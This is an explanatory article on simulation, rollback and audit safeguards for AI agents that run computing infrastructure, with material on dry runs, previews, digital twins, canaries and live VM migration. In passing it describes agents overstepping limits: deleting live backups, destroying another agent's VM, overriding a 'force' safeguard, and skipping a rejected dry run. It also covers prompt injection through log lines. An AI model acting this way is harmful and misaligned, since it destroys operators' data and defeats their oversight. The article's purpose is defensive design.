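# Simulation, Rollback and Audit Records for AI Agents That Operate Computing Infrastructure

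## What does an autonomous infrastructure manager do, and how can it cause harm?

An autonomous infrastructure manager is software that decides on changes to computing infrastructure and carries them out without a person typing each command. It moves running workloads between servers, switches servers on and off, and edits the configuration of live systems. Data centres have used rule-based managers for years. Newer managers use a language model, which reads a request in ordinary words, inspects the system, and uses a set of tools to carry out operations one at a time, choosing each based on the result of the last. A language model that uses tools in this way is called an agent.

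The physical servers are called hosts. A host runs several virtual machines (VMs), which are software computers that share its processors, memory and network links and can move to another host. Operators manage hosts and VMs through the control plane, the service that accepts management commands, checks the sender's permissions and passes the work on. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares a public cloud provider's programming interface to the system calls of an operating system. Whether an engineer writes a program, types a command, edits a configuration file or clicks through a web page, the request ends as calls to that same interface.

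Operators can give orders one at a time, or they can use desired-state management, in which they declare a target and software works out the orders. For example, an operator declares that a web service should run as five copies (replicas). The software compares this target with its information about what is running and issues the calls needed to close the gap. Kubernetes, a common system for running services on clusters, repeats the comparison continuously, while Terraform, a tool for declaring cloud resources in files, performs it when an engineer runs the tool. This convenience can hide how large a change is. Yang and colleagues had agents switch a VM on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" type to "spot", which requires destroying the VM and creating another. In Terraform, the switch takes an edit to a single attribute, and the tool then destroys and replaces the VM automatically.

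Agents reach these interfaces through tools, which are named operations with a description and parameters for the model to fill in. Many vendors now publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to language models. OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift platform, documents an MCP server with tools to restart, pause and clone VMs. An agent can also have much deeper access. In *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for infrastructure agents, the agent has full administrator rights and the same interfaces as a human operator, including the hardware's power controls.

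### Emptying a host to save electricity

Suppose an operator asks an agent to cut a cluster's electricity use overnight without interrupting any service. The cluster has twelve hosts, and host 7 is nearly idle. A competent agent would proceed roughly like this:

1. It reads the load on every host and the memory and processor time that each VM has reserved, and works out that the other eleven can absorb what runs on host 7.
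2. It picks a destination for each VM and closes host 7 to new ones, so that nothing lands there halfway through.
3. It moves the VMs by live migration: each keeps running while its memory travels to the destination, apart from a brief pause at the handover.
4. It confirms that host 7 is empty and that the moved VMs still answer.
5. It shuts down the host's operating system and turns the power off.
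6. When demand returns, it switches host 7 on again and moves some VMs back.

The last step needs out-of-band power control, in which a separate management controller can switch the server on or off even when the server's operating system is not working. Red Hat's *Power Management* describes how management software uses this kind of controller to bypass the operating system of a faulty host and reboot the machine.

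None of this requires a language model. Distributed Power Management, a feature of VMware's virtualization software, compares the processor and memory demand of the VMs in a cluster with the capacity of its hosts. If there is enough spare capacity, it migrates VMs off one or more hosts and powers those hosts down. It powers them on again when capacity runs short. Watcher, the optimization service of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, does much the same but keeps a minimum number of empty hosts switched on. According to OpenStack's *Saving Energy Strategy*, that minimum is the larger of a fixed number and a percentage of the hosts that are running VMs. If these are set to two and ten per cent, a cluster with forty occupied hosts would keep four empty hosts on. OpenStack's *Watcher Documentation* (2026) still lists the strategy and the two actions it depends on, "Migrate" and "Change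 Node Power State".

In these products, code that engineers wrote in advance sets the order of the steps and the reserve of spare hosts. An agent has to get both right each time, using whatever it knows of the tools. For instance, the VMware API call that puts a host into standby does not itself start moving running VMs to other hosts, so an agent that assumes it does will skip step 3 without noticing. Tool builders can enforce the order in the tool itself. A community-made MCP server for VMware, listed in the Glama directory, will not shut down or reboot a host outside maintenance mode unless the caller sets a "force" argument to true. But the caller is the agent, so it can override this safeguard unless other software reserves that argument for a person.

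Even a correct sequence can go wrong. The other eleven hosts may run short of memory when the morning load arrives, or the power command may reach a host with a similar name. Host 7 may also fail to power back on. VMware warns that its power manager might switch off hosts it cannot switch back on if nobody has tested their wake-up first.

### The stages of a safeguarded change

A cautious design places checks around the operation, each aimed at errors that the others tend to miss.

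| Stage | In the host-emptying request | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent writes down which VMs go where and which host goes dark. | A misread goal or a wrong target, before any command has run. |
| Simulate | Software sends the plan through the system's own checks without applying it (a dry run), or computes the result on a model of the cluster (a what-if simulation). | Invalid commands and foreseeable shortages, such as a destination with too little memory. |
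| Approve | A person or a written policy accepts or refuses that exact plan. | A workable plan that is unwise tonight, perhaps because a big sale opens at midnight. |
| Save state | Software stores the current placement of the VMs and the settings about to change. | A missing way back, while stopping still costs nothing. |
| Execute | An execution gateway, a separate service that holds the credentials, carries out only the steps that pass its checks. | Commands outside the approved plan, and a failure partway through. |
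| Verify | Monitoring tests the services themselves. | Damage behind a success message, such as a VM that moved but lost its network. |
| Keep or undo | The operator, or a rule set beforehand, lets the change stand or reverses it. | A change that ran as planned and still left things worse. |
| Record | The operation log keeps the request, the approval, the commands and the observed results. | Repeated errors, and accounts of the event that do not match what happened. |

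The table lists recording last, but the log has to start with the proposal if it is to include refused and abandoned plans. Approval comes between simulation and execution so that the approver can consider the plan's likely effects while it can still be refused.

Conventional automation already has several of these stages. In Watcher, a preset determines whether a plan launches automatically or waits for an administrator's confirmation. According to OpenStack's documentation, it also determines whether an error stops the whole operation or triggers a rollback, a return to the earlier state. The component that carries out the plan sends a notification as each action begins and, in the documented release, tries to restore the previous state if an action fails. Google runs its production agents through a similar cycle of planning, checking, executing and verifying.

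### Blast radius and reversibility

The harm a mistake does depends on its blast radius and on whether it can be undone. The blast radius is the set of machines, data and users that a mistaken change can affect. For a botched migration off host 7, it includes the VMs on that host, the VMs on the destination hosts, which now share their memory and processors with the migrated VMs, and every service that depends on any of them. The agent's credentials set the outer limit. An agent that is only allowed to power off host 7 cannot power off the rest of the cluster, even if it wrongly decides that it should.

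Whether a change can be taken back varies by operation, and three classes cover most cases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives formal definitions. An action $a$ is reversible if some inverse $a^{-1}$ exists such that

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

which means that running the action and then its inverse leaves the world as if neither had happened. Changing a replica count from five to three comes close: set it back to five and the declared configuration is exactly what it was.

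An offsettable action ("compensable" in the paper) has no exact inverse, but a further operation can bring the system to an acceptable state. For example, stopping a service is offsettable because restarting it lets it respond to requests again, although this does not undo the requests that failed in between or recover data the service held only in memory.

An action is irreversible if no such operation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. Deleting a storage volume and its backups is irreversible unless somebody kept another copy out of reach. An agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a volume and its backups. The scheme follows the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, in which a long transaction consists of smaller steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it.

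Sorting real operations is harder than defining the classes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, with one for calls that change nothing and one for changes that are hard to recover from because someone outside has to step in or the effort has no known bound. They put changes to availability and to physical state in that hard-to-recover level, so switching off a host would land there, even though a tested management controller can usually switch it on again. They also set three conditions for calling a change fully restorable:

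- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever made the change already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An undo command by itself guarantees none of these. Whether an action can be reversed may also change during the operation. For example, an agent can send a VM back to host 7 while that host is running and has room, but once host 7 is powered off, the agent must first start it successfully.

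Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by this scheme. They judged that 333 don't change state and that 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. So the labels are better evidence that irreversible tools are common among those available to agents than of the exact proportion.

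Whether an action can be undone does not indicate how many users it affects. Deleting the disk of a forgotten test VM is irreversible but may affect nobody. Pushing a wrong network setting to every host takes all users offline until someone corrects it, even if the correction is a single line.

### Why an agent's mistakes differ from a script's or a person's

Scripts and people also delete the wrong things. A script repeats the mistake its author wrote into it on every run, and a reviewer can find that mistake by reading the code. An agent composes its commands as it works, based on how it interprets the situation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists ways that interpretation can fail. For example, the agent might confuse production with a test environment because their names look alike, or act on outdated measurements.

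An invented case illustrates the problem. An agent has orders to keep a database's disks below 80 per cent full and finds a backup volume at 95 per cent. It assumes that a folder named "active" holds backups still being compiled and deletes the contents, but the folder holds the restore points in use. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so neither a syntax check nor a permission check would stop it. The case shows why permission to act is a poor test of whether an action is sensible, though it cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

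Speed makes such a misreading more harmful. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google's site reliability engineers use AI, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues observe that the speed and scale of agents can make a failure spread much further and faster than one caused by a human operator. A technician emptying twenty hosts by hand would probably notice trouble at the third, but an agent could empty all twenty before the monitoring charts refresh. A script is as fast, but someone can read it before it runs, whereas nobody has reviewed the decisions an agent makes as it works.

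An agent's credentials determine which systems its decisions can affect. Developers can easily run an agent under their own accounts, which may give it access to everything they have ever needed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out at Google because, they argue, one bad prompt could bring down the company's serving infrastructure worldwide. They require agents to have separate identities, with access granted on demand. Narrower access need not make an agent less capable. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) tested agents on 240 tasks in two simulated environments and found that extra information, tools and access sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and sometimes lowered it. Simulations leave out much of what makes live operations difficult, but the results weaken the case for granting full access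 by default to make agents more capable.

An agent may also be misled by the text it reads. Tickets, error messages and log lines often contain words that outsiders wrote, and a language model receives them through the same channel as its instructions. An attacker who can get a sentence into a log, perhaps just by sending a web server an odd request, can therefore try to give the agent instructions, which is called prompt injection. A script that searches logs for error codes cannot follow such instructions, and a technician who found a log entry saying to disable the firewall would probably be suspicious rather than obey it.

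Agents can also cause harm when each does what its operator asked. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on one VM. Agent A is told to destroy the VM permanently, and agent B is told to replace it by destroying and recreating it. If B destroys the VM first, A's attempt fails because the VM is gone. B then creates the replacement, and A tries again and destroys it. A has no reason to stop, because the cloud provider's error message shows only that the operation failed and includes nothing about B's purpose.

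## What can a dry run or a simulation reveal before a change is made?

Ways of trying out a change differ mainly in how much of the real system they use. The simplest methods check only the file or command in question. Dry runs against the live system and what-if simulations on a model are more realistic, and the most realistic method is to make the real change on a few machines and observe the result. Each method tests the change against something, such as a grammar, a server's rules, a record of what exists or a model of the network, and can catch only the errors that this comparison reveals.

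### Checks on the text alone

Engineers who declare infrastructure in files usually begin with two checks that run on their own machines. A syntax check catches formatting errors, such as a missing bracket or wrong indentation. A schema check compares the file with a list of the resource types and properties that the cloud provider accepts, so it catches a misspelt or invented property. Neither check contacts the provider, so a file can pass both and still specify a disk image that the provider withdrew last year or a machine type that the chosen region does not offer.

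In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to write templates for 153 tasks on Amazon's cloud. They ran each template through a syntax checker and a schema checker, then tried to deploy those that passed in an empty test account. Of these, 42.7 per cent failed to deploy. The most common error, about 15 per cent of the total, was a parameter without a value, which appeared only when Amazon's service received the template.

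Published templates did no better. For their test set, the researchers collected 465 templates from Amazon's samples and public code repositories that passed the schema check, but only 200 deployed successfully in a trial. Common causes of failure included missing parameter values and references to networks or other templates that the test account did not contain. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well write fewer broken templates, but the checks would still run without information about the account where a template will be deployed.

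### Dry runs against the live system

Kubernetes offers a client-side and a server-side dry run, and the commands for them differ by one word. The client-side version runs on the user's machine and never contacts the cluster, so it misses some errors. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of a bad name for a custom resource, which is an object type that users add to a cluster. A client-side run cannot catch this error because only the server validates those names.

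A server-side dry run sends the cluster's API server a request flagged as a dry run, and the server handles it almost like a real one. It fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which can refuse or rewrite a request before the server stores it. The server then returns the finished object without storing it. The kubectl diff command compares this object with the live one and lists the differences, which helps when defaults or admission controllers have altered fields that the submitted change did not touch.

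Some admission controllers run as separate services, and one of these might make a real change when it receives a request, such as writing to an outside database. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if every controller involved has declared that it has no side effects in that mode. Otherwise, the server rejects the dry run with an error, according to the design proposal *KEP-576*. This is safe, but an agent might respond by skipping the dry run and sending the real request, unless an execution gateway stops it.

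A dry run doesn't test what a cluster does after it accepts a change. Normally, controllers respond to a stored object by starting containers, connecting them to the network and so on. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, written for a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, explains that during a dry run the controllers do nothing, no containers start and nothing contacts external systems. A request to run version 2.4 of a program can therefore pass even if nobody ever published that version. The server would accept the real request too, but moments later the cluster would fail to fetch the program.

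### Previews of what will differ

Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages and their attributes. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes how the plan command refreshes this record with current data from the provider, compares it with the configuration files, and lists the resources Terraform would create, update or destroy. Values that don't exist yet, such as the identifier of a new machine, appear as "known after apply". Terraform can also output the plan as structured data, with the values before and after each change, so that other software can check it.

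The comparison covers declared attributes, and that can leave out the thing that matters most. Suppose an agent has to encrypt the disk that holds a shop's orders. It changes one setting in the configuration from false to true. Suppose also that the provider can set encryption only when it creates a disk. A simplified version of the plan would read:

```
# disk.orders must be replaced
-/+ name      = "orders"
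    size_gb   = 500
  ~ encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Every line of the plan is correct. Terraform will delete the disk and create an empty, encrypted one with the same name and size. The orders on the old disk are not an attribute in the configuration, so the comparison does not include them. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the same summary line appears when Terraform replaces a randomly generated name, which is harmless.

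To tell these two cases apart, a reviewer needs facts from outside the plan: what the disk holds, whether a copy will survive the deletion, and who will put the data on the new disk. In the structured version of the plan, a replacement is listed as the actions "delete" and "create", so a software rule can at least block any plan that deletes a disk or a database until somebody names a tested backup.

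Microsoft's Azure offers a similar preview, the what-if operation, for files written in Bicep, its language for declaring resources. Azure first runs its validation checks and then predicts the changes. Its summary can also mislead. In an example in Microsoft's *Bicep What-If*, the last line reads "1 to modify", although the change deletes one of a virtual network's two subnets. Azure treats the subnet as a property of the network, so the summary counts the deletion as a modification, though the deletion is shown further up in the output. A rule that checked only the summary for deletions would allow this change.

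Azure's preview can report changes that will not happen. It shows some properties that Azure fills in by default as deleted, and it always shows a property as changed if its value depends on looking up another resource. Microsoft calls such results noise, and reviewers who see a lot of it may start to skim.

The omissions are more serious. Resources that a file deploys through links to other templates don't appear. The preview also stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels whatever remains "Ignore". It gives the same label to existing resources that the deployment will leave alone, so an agent can't tell from the label whether a resource will be left alone or was never examined. In rare cases a whole module is missing from the results, and versions of the Azure command line before 2.75.0 show no message when this happens. An agent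 that finds no deletions in the output could easily conclude that the deployment is safe to run.

Another difficulty is that what-if, by default, needs the same write access as the deployment it previews, so an agent with credentials for the preview can also make the change. The ProviderNoRbac setting checks only for read permission on each resource. Microsoft also offers a snapshot command that compares versions of the infrastructure description without connecting to Azure. It can expose an unintended change in the file's logic, but it cannot check the live resources.

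### Models of capacity and of networks

A plan that lists every resource correctly may still leave a service without enough memory. Answering that question takes a what-if simulation. In the earlier example of emptying host 7, let $m_i$ be the memory that VM $i$ needs, $C_j$ the memory of host $j$, $r_j$ the part of it that the operator keeps in reserve, and $V_j$ the set of VMs that would run on host $j$ after the move. The plan is feasible if

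$$\sum_{i \in V_j} m_i \le C_j - r_j \quad \text{for every remaining host } j.$$

Each VM has to fit on a single host. Suppose host 7 runs one VM that needs 48 GB, and each of the other eleven hosts has 20 GB free. Those hosts have 220 GB free in total, but none has room for the VM. An agent that only adds up the free memory would go ahead with the move, while a simulation that places each VM on a host would show that the plan fails.

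The result depends on the source of the $m_i$ values. If they were measured at two in the morning, the placement may fail during office hours. The operator should therefore use the expected peak, although the result may then be wrong if the forecast is. The model also does not account for rules that were left out of it, such as a rule that two copies of the same database must not share a host. The operator needs a separate forecast to tell whether the migration itself will finish in time.

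A mistaken change to a route or a firewall rule can make machines unreachable. Batfish, an open-source network analyser, looks for such mistakes without running a network. It reads the configuration files of the routers and switches, computes the routes they would produce, and checks whole classes of traffic, for example whether any outside address can reach the database. Engineers can run the same check on the old and new configurations and compare the results. Because Batfish relies on a model of how each vendor's equipment behaves, it can't be expected to reproduce a bug in the equipment's software.

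Emulation reproduces the real network more closely. CrystalNet, which Microsoft built for its own network, runs the vendors' device software on virtual machines or in containers, connects them in the production network's layout and loads the production configurations. This can expose software bugs that an analyser would miss, but it needs many more machines. It lacks the physical forwarding chips and the full production traffic, so it predicts overload poorly.

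An emulator can also show what happens halfway through a change, which a comparison of the start and the end leaves out. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, used emulators to score agents on network tasks. Each action turns a network state into the next one, and a run counts as safe only if the constraints $\mathcal{C}$ hold after every action:

$$s_t \models \mathcal{C} \quad \text{for all } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

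Under this rule, an agent that repairs a broken link by temporarily disabling a working one can reach the right final state and still fail on safety. *NetArena* is a benchmark and does not screen commands sent to a production network, but a gate could apply the same rule to a proposed sequence of commands. For host 7, the gate would check memory after each migration as well as at the end.

### Digital twins

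A digital twin starts from current data and may include power and cooling as well as computers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) places the twin between the software that plans a change and the software that carries it out. The planner uses linear constraints, which are simple enough to solve for a whole set of sites at once but leave out much of what happens during a transition. For example, the cooling at a new site may be able to handle a large computing job once conditions are steady, but the racks could still overheat while the coolant flow adjusts.

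The twin would simulate the proposed change with a more detailed model and return either a validation certificate or a rejection identifying the limit the change would break. After a rejection, the planner would rule out that option and try again. The execution layer would submit only commands that have a certificate. If the infrastructure changed between validation and execution, the certificate would expire and the plan would go back for another evaluation.

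Cruzes also addresses the risk that an outdated twin could make the certificates worthless. If technicians replace a pump or add a fibre route and nobody updates the twin, it continues to approve plans based on the old site. The proposed design uses the difference between each prediction and the measured outcome to correct the twin. This should reveal an outdated model, but only after somebody has acted on a wrong prediction. Even a long run of accurate predictions at light load is little evidence that the twin will be accurate at heavy load.

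### Canaries

In a canary, operators make the real change on a small part of the system first, then compare error rates and response times on the changed machines with those on the unchanged ones. Programs start, connect to other services and handle real traffic, so a canary runs all the code that a dry run skips. A faulty change can still harm users, but it reaches fewer of them than a full rollout would.

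The size of the canary limits what it can catch. If a fault shows up on a fraction $p$ of hosts and the operator picks $n$ hosts at random from a large fleet, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is about

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A single canary host has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one host in twenty. Twenty hosts raise the chance to 64 per cent, and sixty raise it to about 95 per cent. In practice the odds may be worse, because engineers tend to pick idle or unimportant machines, which may lack the conditions that trigger the fault on busy ones.

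Some faults appear only at scale. Emptying one host out of twelve may go smoothly, while emptying four leaves the other eight short of memory. A slow memory leak may take longer to appear than operators are willing to wait. Some changes can't be tried on a small part of the system first, such as an edit to a permission that covers the whole account.

### When a clean result misleads

The most common problem is that the system changes after the preview. Terraform partly addresses this by letting an engineer save a plan to a file and apply it later. It then performs only the changes listed in the plan. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each version of the state file carries an identifier for its series and a serial number that rises with every new version. The saved plan includes both. To detect a stale plan, Terraform compares them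 with the latest state file before applying the plan. HashiCorp's hosted service also discards a saved plan automatically if another run changes the state before someone confirms the plan.

These numbers track Terraform's record, which can differ from the live system. If an engineer opens a firewall port through the provider's web page, Terraform writes no new version of the state file. The serial number still matches, so Terraform treats the saved plan as current.

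A version condition ties the check to the live object instead. Every Kubernetes object has a version number, and an update can include the number that its sender last read. If the object has changed since then, the server refuses the update. A condition on an object's unique identifier works similarly. It would help in a case that Li and colleagues describe, where one agent destroys a VM that another has just created as a replacement. If the command to destroy had included the original VM's identifier, it would not have matched the replacement.

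But such a condition protects only the object whose version it checks. Suppose an agent plans to move a VM to host 3 because host 3 has room, but another user starts a large VM there first. The VM to be moved hasn't changed, so its version still matches and the condition doesn't block the move, even though host 3 may no longer have room.

Re-checking the whole plan just before execution, as Cruzes proposes, would catch this. It leaves less time for conditions to change, but they can still change between the check and the command. Long operations leave more time for that, so an agent that empties a host should repeat the check before every migration. Reserving the memory on the destination host ensures that the memory stays available, but keeps other work off the host during the move.

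A preview can start from an inaccurate description of the live system. This happens with configuration drift, when the live system departs from its declared configuration, perhaps because an engineer applied an emergency fix by hand, an automatic update changed a setting, or a bug left a resource half configured. If the difference is in an attribute that Terraform tracks, the next plan will list it as something to correct. For example, the plan might propose closing port 8443, and the reviewer may not know that a colleague opened it in an emergency to keep a service running.

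Agents are not yet dependable at finding drift. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested two agent designs on a benchmark of injected faults, using an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. A standard agent completed 28.0 per cent of the tasks correctly. Their own system, which must check a property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion, completed 43.8 per cent correctly.

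They then made one monitoring tool return empty text instead of data. The standard agent scored 27.3 per cent on average and the new system 50.0 per cent. A system should not do better with a broken tool than with a working one, so differences of a few points probably mean little here. The tasks also test general fault diagnosis, which is only a stand-in for detecting drift. Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem for any check an agent runs, because an empty log looks the same whether the service is quiet or the tool is faulty.

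A preview can also miss a dependency even when its data is accurate. For example, Terraform can show that a change will release a network address that no declared resource uses. But a business partner's firewall may accept traffic only from that address, and none of the operator's files mention this. Traffic records from the past few weeks would probably show the connection, though they could miss a job that runs once a quarter.

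Other operations have no dry-run mode. A tool built for agents may leave out the underlying interface's preview option, and a command to cut a server's power usually has nothing to preview, though VMware's software can simulate the wider effect of powering a host off. The usual substitute is to rehearse the change in another environment. In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues created the resources in a separate account, checked them and then removed everything. Such an account starts out empty and with default quotas, so a rehearsal there cannot reveal a clash with resources that exist only in production.

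Finally, a change may pass every check and still fail when it runs, as happened with the request for a program version that nobody had published. Better previews can reduce such failures, but the operator still has to watch the services during the change and have a rollback ready.

### Systems that make an agent simulate first

Several recent designs make simulation compulsory instead of leaving the choice to the agent. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement much like the one Cruzes proposes. A digital twin tests each candidate plan for power balance, temperature margins, network delay and regulatory compliance. Rejected plans go back to the planner with the offending configuration excluded. The paper presents this as a guarantee that no unvalidated action reaches the physical infrastructure, and the tradeoff is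 a longer control cycle. The guarantee ensures only that validation happens before execution, so a harmful action can still pass if the twin is wrong.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a close parallel in laboratory automation. Before any equipment moves, a controller copies the current state of a digital twin and runs the agent's whole block of commands on the copy. Making a new copy each time keeps the simulation from starting with an old snapshot, but the copy can be no more accurate than the twin.

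*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies the idea to security. It describes a system that investigates signs of an intruder moving through a company's network and recommends responses, such as cutting a machine off. Isolating the wrong machine can do more damage than the intruder, so the system tries out each response in a "Response Sandbox", a digital twin of the network. The sandbox should reveal, for example, that the suspicious machine is the only working DNS server, without which other computers could not look up names. The system then attaches a report of the predicted impact to the incident record.

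The paper's evaluation supports its detector, but this sandbox remains a proposal that none of the four reported results tests. Those results cover data loading speed, the delay before an alert, detection accuracy (0.91 precision and 0.87 recall on held-out data) and the time from alert to recommendation. The breakdown of that last time accounts for the full median of 6.33 seconds and includes no sandbox stage. The trained policy also chooses among five investigative steps, none of which isolates anything.

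Zhang and colleagues measured how often six models succeeded when they had to test their templates. After each failed check or deployment in the test account, the model received the error and revised its template. Average success rose from 24.6 per cent on the first attempt to 74.8 per cent within fifteen attempts.

A template that deploys may still not meet the task's requirements. The researchers compared the final templates for 51 of the tasks with a cloud engineer's list of each task's requirements, and on average only 25.2 per cent had all the required resources and settings. Error messages help a model produce a template that the provider will accept, but a template that omits a required setting may produce no error.

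Their 42.7 per cent figure also covers only how often new templates fail after passing the text checks. An operator would want to know what share of harmful changes to running systems a plan or a what-if preview would stop, and neither HashiCorp's tutorial nor Microsoft's guide gives a figure for that. The results on user intent are a reason not to assume that the share is high, because a preview of a valid but mistaken template only lists the changes, and somebody still has to notice that they are wrong.

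## How is a live migration tested, and until when can it be called off?

To empty host 7, an agent has to move each VM while people are using it. Memory is the hard part because it may hold tens of gigabytes and changes constantly. Stopping a 64 GB VM, copying its memory and starting it on the other host would take it offline for most of a minute, even over a fast link. Most virtualization platforms use pre-copy by default, according to *A Machine Learning Approach to Live Migration Modeling* (Jo, Cho and Egger, 2017). The source host sends the memory while the VM runs and pauses the VM only for the last part.

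Clark, Fraser and colleagues (2005), in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines*, built this method into Xen, a hypervisor (the software that runs VMs on a host). They treat the move from host A to host B as a transaction:

1. Host A asks host B for room. B confirms that it has the resources and reserves them. If it lacks them, the VM continues on A unaffected.
2. Host A sends every page of the VM's memory, a page being a 4 KB block, while the VM runs. The hypervisor write-protects the pages, so the first write to each page triggers a fault, which marks the page as changed.
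3. Host A sends the pages that changed during the first round, then those that changed during the second, and so on.
4. Host A pauses the VM and sends the remaining changed pages and the state of the processor. Both hosts now have a complete copy, but A's is still the primary one.
5. Host B reports that its copy is consistent. Once A has acknowledged this, it may discard its own.
6. The VM resumes on B and announces to the local network that its address has moved.

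In one test, the researchers moved a web server with 800 MB of memory while it ran at 90 per cent of its maximum load. The first round sent 677 MB, the second 127 MB and the third 39 MB. The host then paused the VM for 210 milliseconds, with 18 MB left to send. The whole migration took 71 seconds, and all 350 simulated clients kept the benchmark's minimum quality of service.

### When does the copying catch up?

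Let $M$ be the VM's memory, $B$ the speed of the link and $D$ the rate at which the VM changes memory that then has to be sent again. The first round takes $M/B$ seconds. During that time the VM changes $D \cdot M/B$ of its memory, which the second round has to send, so each round takes $D/B$ times as long as the one before. Counting from zero, *Virtual Machine Migration Planning in Software-Defined Networks* (2014) gives the length of round $i$ as

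$$T_i = \frac{M D^i}{B^{i+1}}.$$

If $D$ is below $B$, the rounds get shorter and the total time approaches

$$T = \frac{M/B}{1 - D/B}.$$

Suppose a VM has 64 GB of memory and changes 0.25 GB per second, and the link carries 1.25 GB per second, the full speed of a 10-gigabit connection. The first round takes 51.2 seconds, and each later round takes a fifth as long as the one before it (10.24, 2.05 and 0.41 seconds). About 0.1 GB is left after the fourth round. If the host then pauses the VM, the last transfer takes about 0.08 seconds. Users wait through this transfer and the switchover, in which host B starts the VM and the network redirects its traffic. The whole migration takes about 64 seconds.

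If the VM instead changes 1.5 GB per second, each round could take as long as the first, 51.2 seconds, and the copying would never catch up. The formula gives even longer rounds, of 61.4 and then 73.7 seconds, but these are impossible because the VM has only 64 GB to change. If the host then paused the VM to finish copying, the pause could also last 51.2 seconds, as long as if it had stopped the VM at the start.

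Hypervisors therefore need a rule for when to stop copying. *SLA-Aware Multiple Migration Planning and Scheduling in SDN-NFV-enabled Clouds* (2021) recommends limiting both the length of the pause and the number of rounds. Clark and colleagues ended the rounds when less than 256 KB remained or when keeping up would have needed more bandwidth than the administrator allowed. When they tested this on a 512 MB VM with a program constantly overwriting half of its memory, the pause lasted 3.5 seconds.

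The formula also shows why an agent should be careful about moving several VMs at once. If five VMs like the one in the first example shared the link equally, each would be copied at 0.25 GB per second, the same rate at which it changes its memory, so the copying would never catch up. Moving all five one after another would take a little over five minutes.

### How good are the forecasts?

The forecast becomes more sensitive to errors in $D$ as $D$ approaches $B$. In the first example, if $D$ were 10 per cent higher than estimated, the migration would take less than two seconds longer than forecast. For a VM that changes 1 GB per second, the formula gives 256 seconds, but the same error would mean the migration took 427 seconds.

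The formula also treats $D$ as constant, while real programs rewrite some pages all the time and rarely touch the others. Clark and colleagues recorded which pages various workloads changed and simulated the transfer at several link speeds. Even in the worst case, one round of pre-copy cut the expected pause to a quarter of that of a plain stop and copy. Later rounds helped less, because the busiest pages change at least as fast as the link can carry them. The result also depended on when the migration began.

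Nathan and colleagues call earlier models "fundamentally flawed", partly because those models ignore this set of busy pages. In tests on 53 workloads, their own model's forecast of the total time was within 12 per cent for nine migrations in ten on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and within 19 per cent on Xen. *Energy-Aware Cloud Management through Progressive SLA Specification* (2014), which uses the simpler kind of formula, cites an error below 7 per cent for the length of the pause. It also notes that the link speed and the rate of change depend on the network and the application, and it works with a range based on past data. Errors are likely to be larger when an operator has to guess those two inputs.

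Jo and colleagues trained a model on measurements from over 40,000 migrations and report that it predicts total migration time about twice as accurately as earlier models, and the pause about five times as accurately. In *Towards smarter live migration*, Cho, Jo and colleagues extended the data to more than 55,000 migrations and used the predictions to choose a migration method for each VM. Compared with always using pre-copy, this cut total migration time by a factor of 1.5 and breaches of performance targets by nearly a factor of ten. These gains are a good reason to measure a VM's workload before moving it, though a model trained on one set of machines needs checking on another.

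Large operators also publish how long these pauses last in practice. *VM Live Migration At Scale* (2018) describes more than a million migrations a month at Google, with a median pause of 50 milliseconds. One pause in a hundred exceeded 300 milliseconds, or about 10,000 a month. Yandex Cloud's *Live migration* reports only that the pause usually does not exceed 10 seconds. Software that treats a three-second silence as a crash could therefore keep working through a typical migration at Google but fail during one at Yandex Cloud.

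The most direct way to test a live migration is to rehearse it. Google Cloud's *Simulate a host maintenance event* describes a command that lets customers see how their applications cope with maintenance. Despite its name, the command triggers the activities of a real maintenance event, including the migration. If the VM doesn't support live migration, the command terminates or restarts it. An agent that assumed the simulation was harmless could stop a machine halfway through a long computation. It is safer to rehearse on a test VM with the same configuration and a realistic load.

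### Checks before the copying starts

A forecast assumes that the VM can run on the destination. The earlier what-if simulation calculates whether the destination has enough memory, and Clark and colleagues' reservation step keeps that memory free during the copying.

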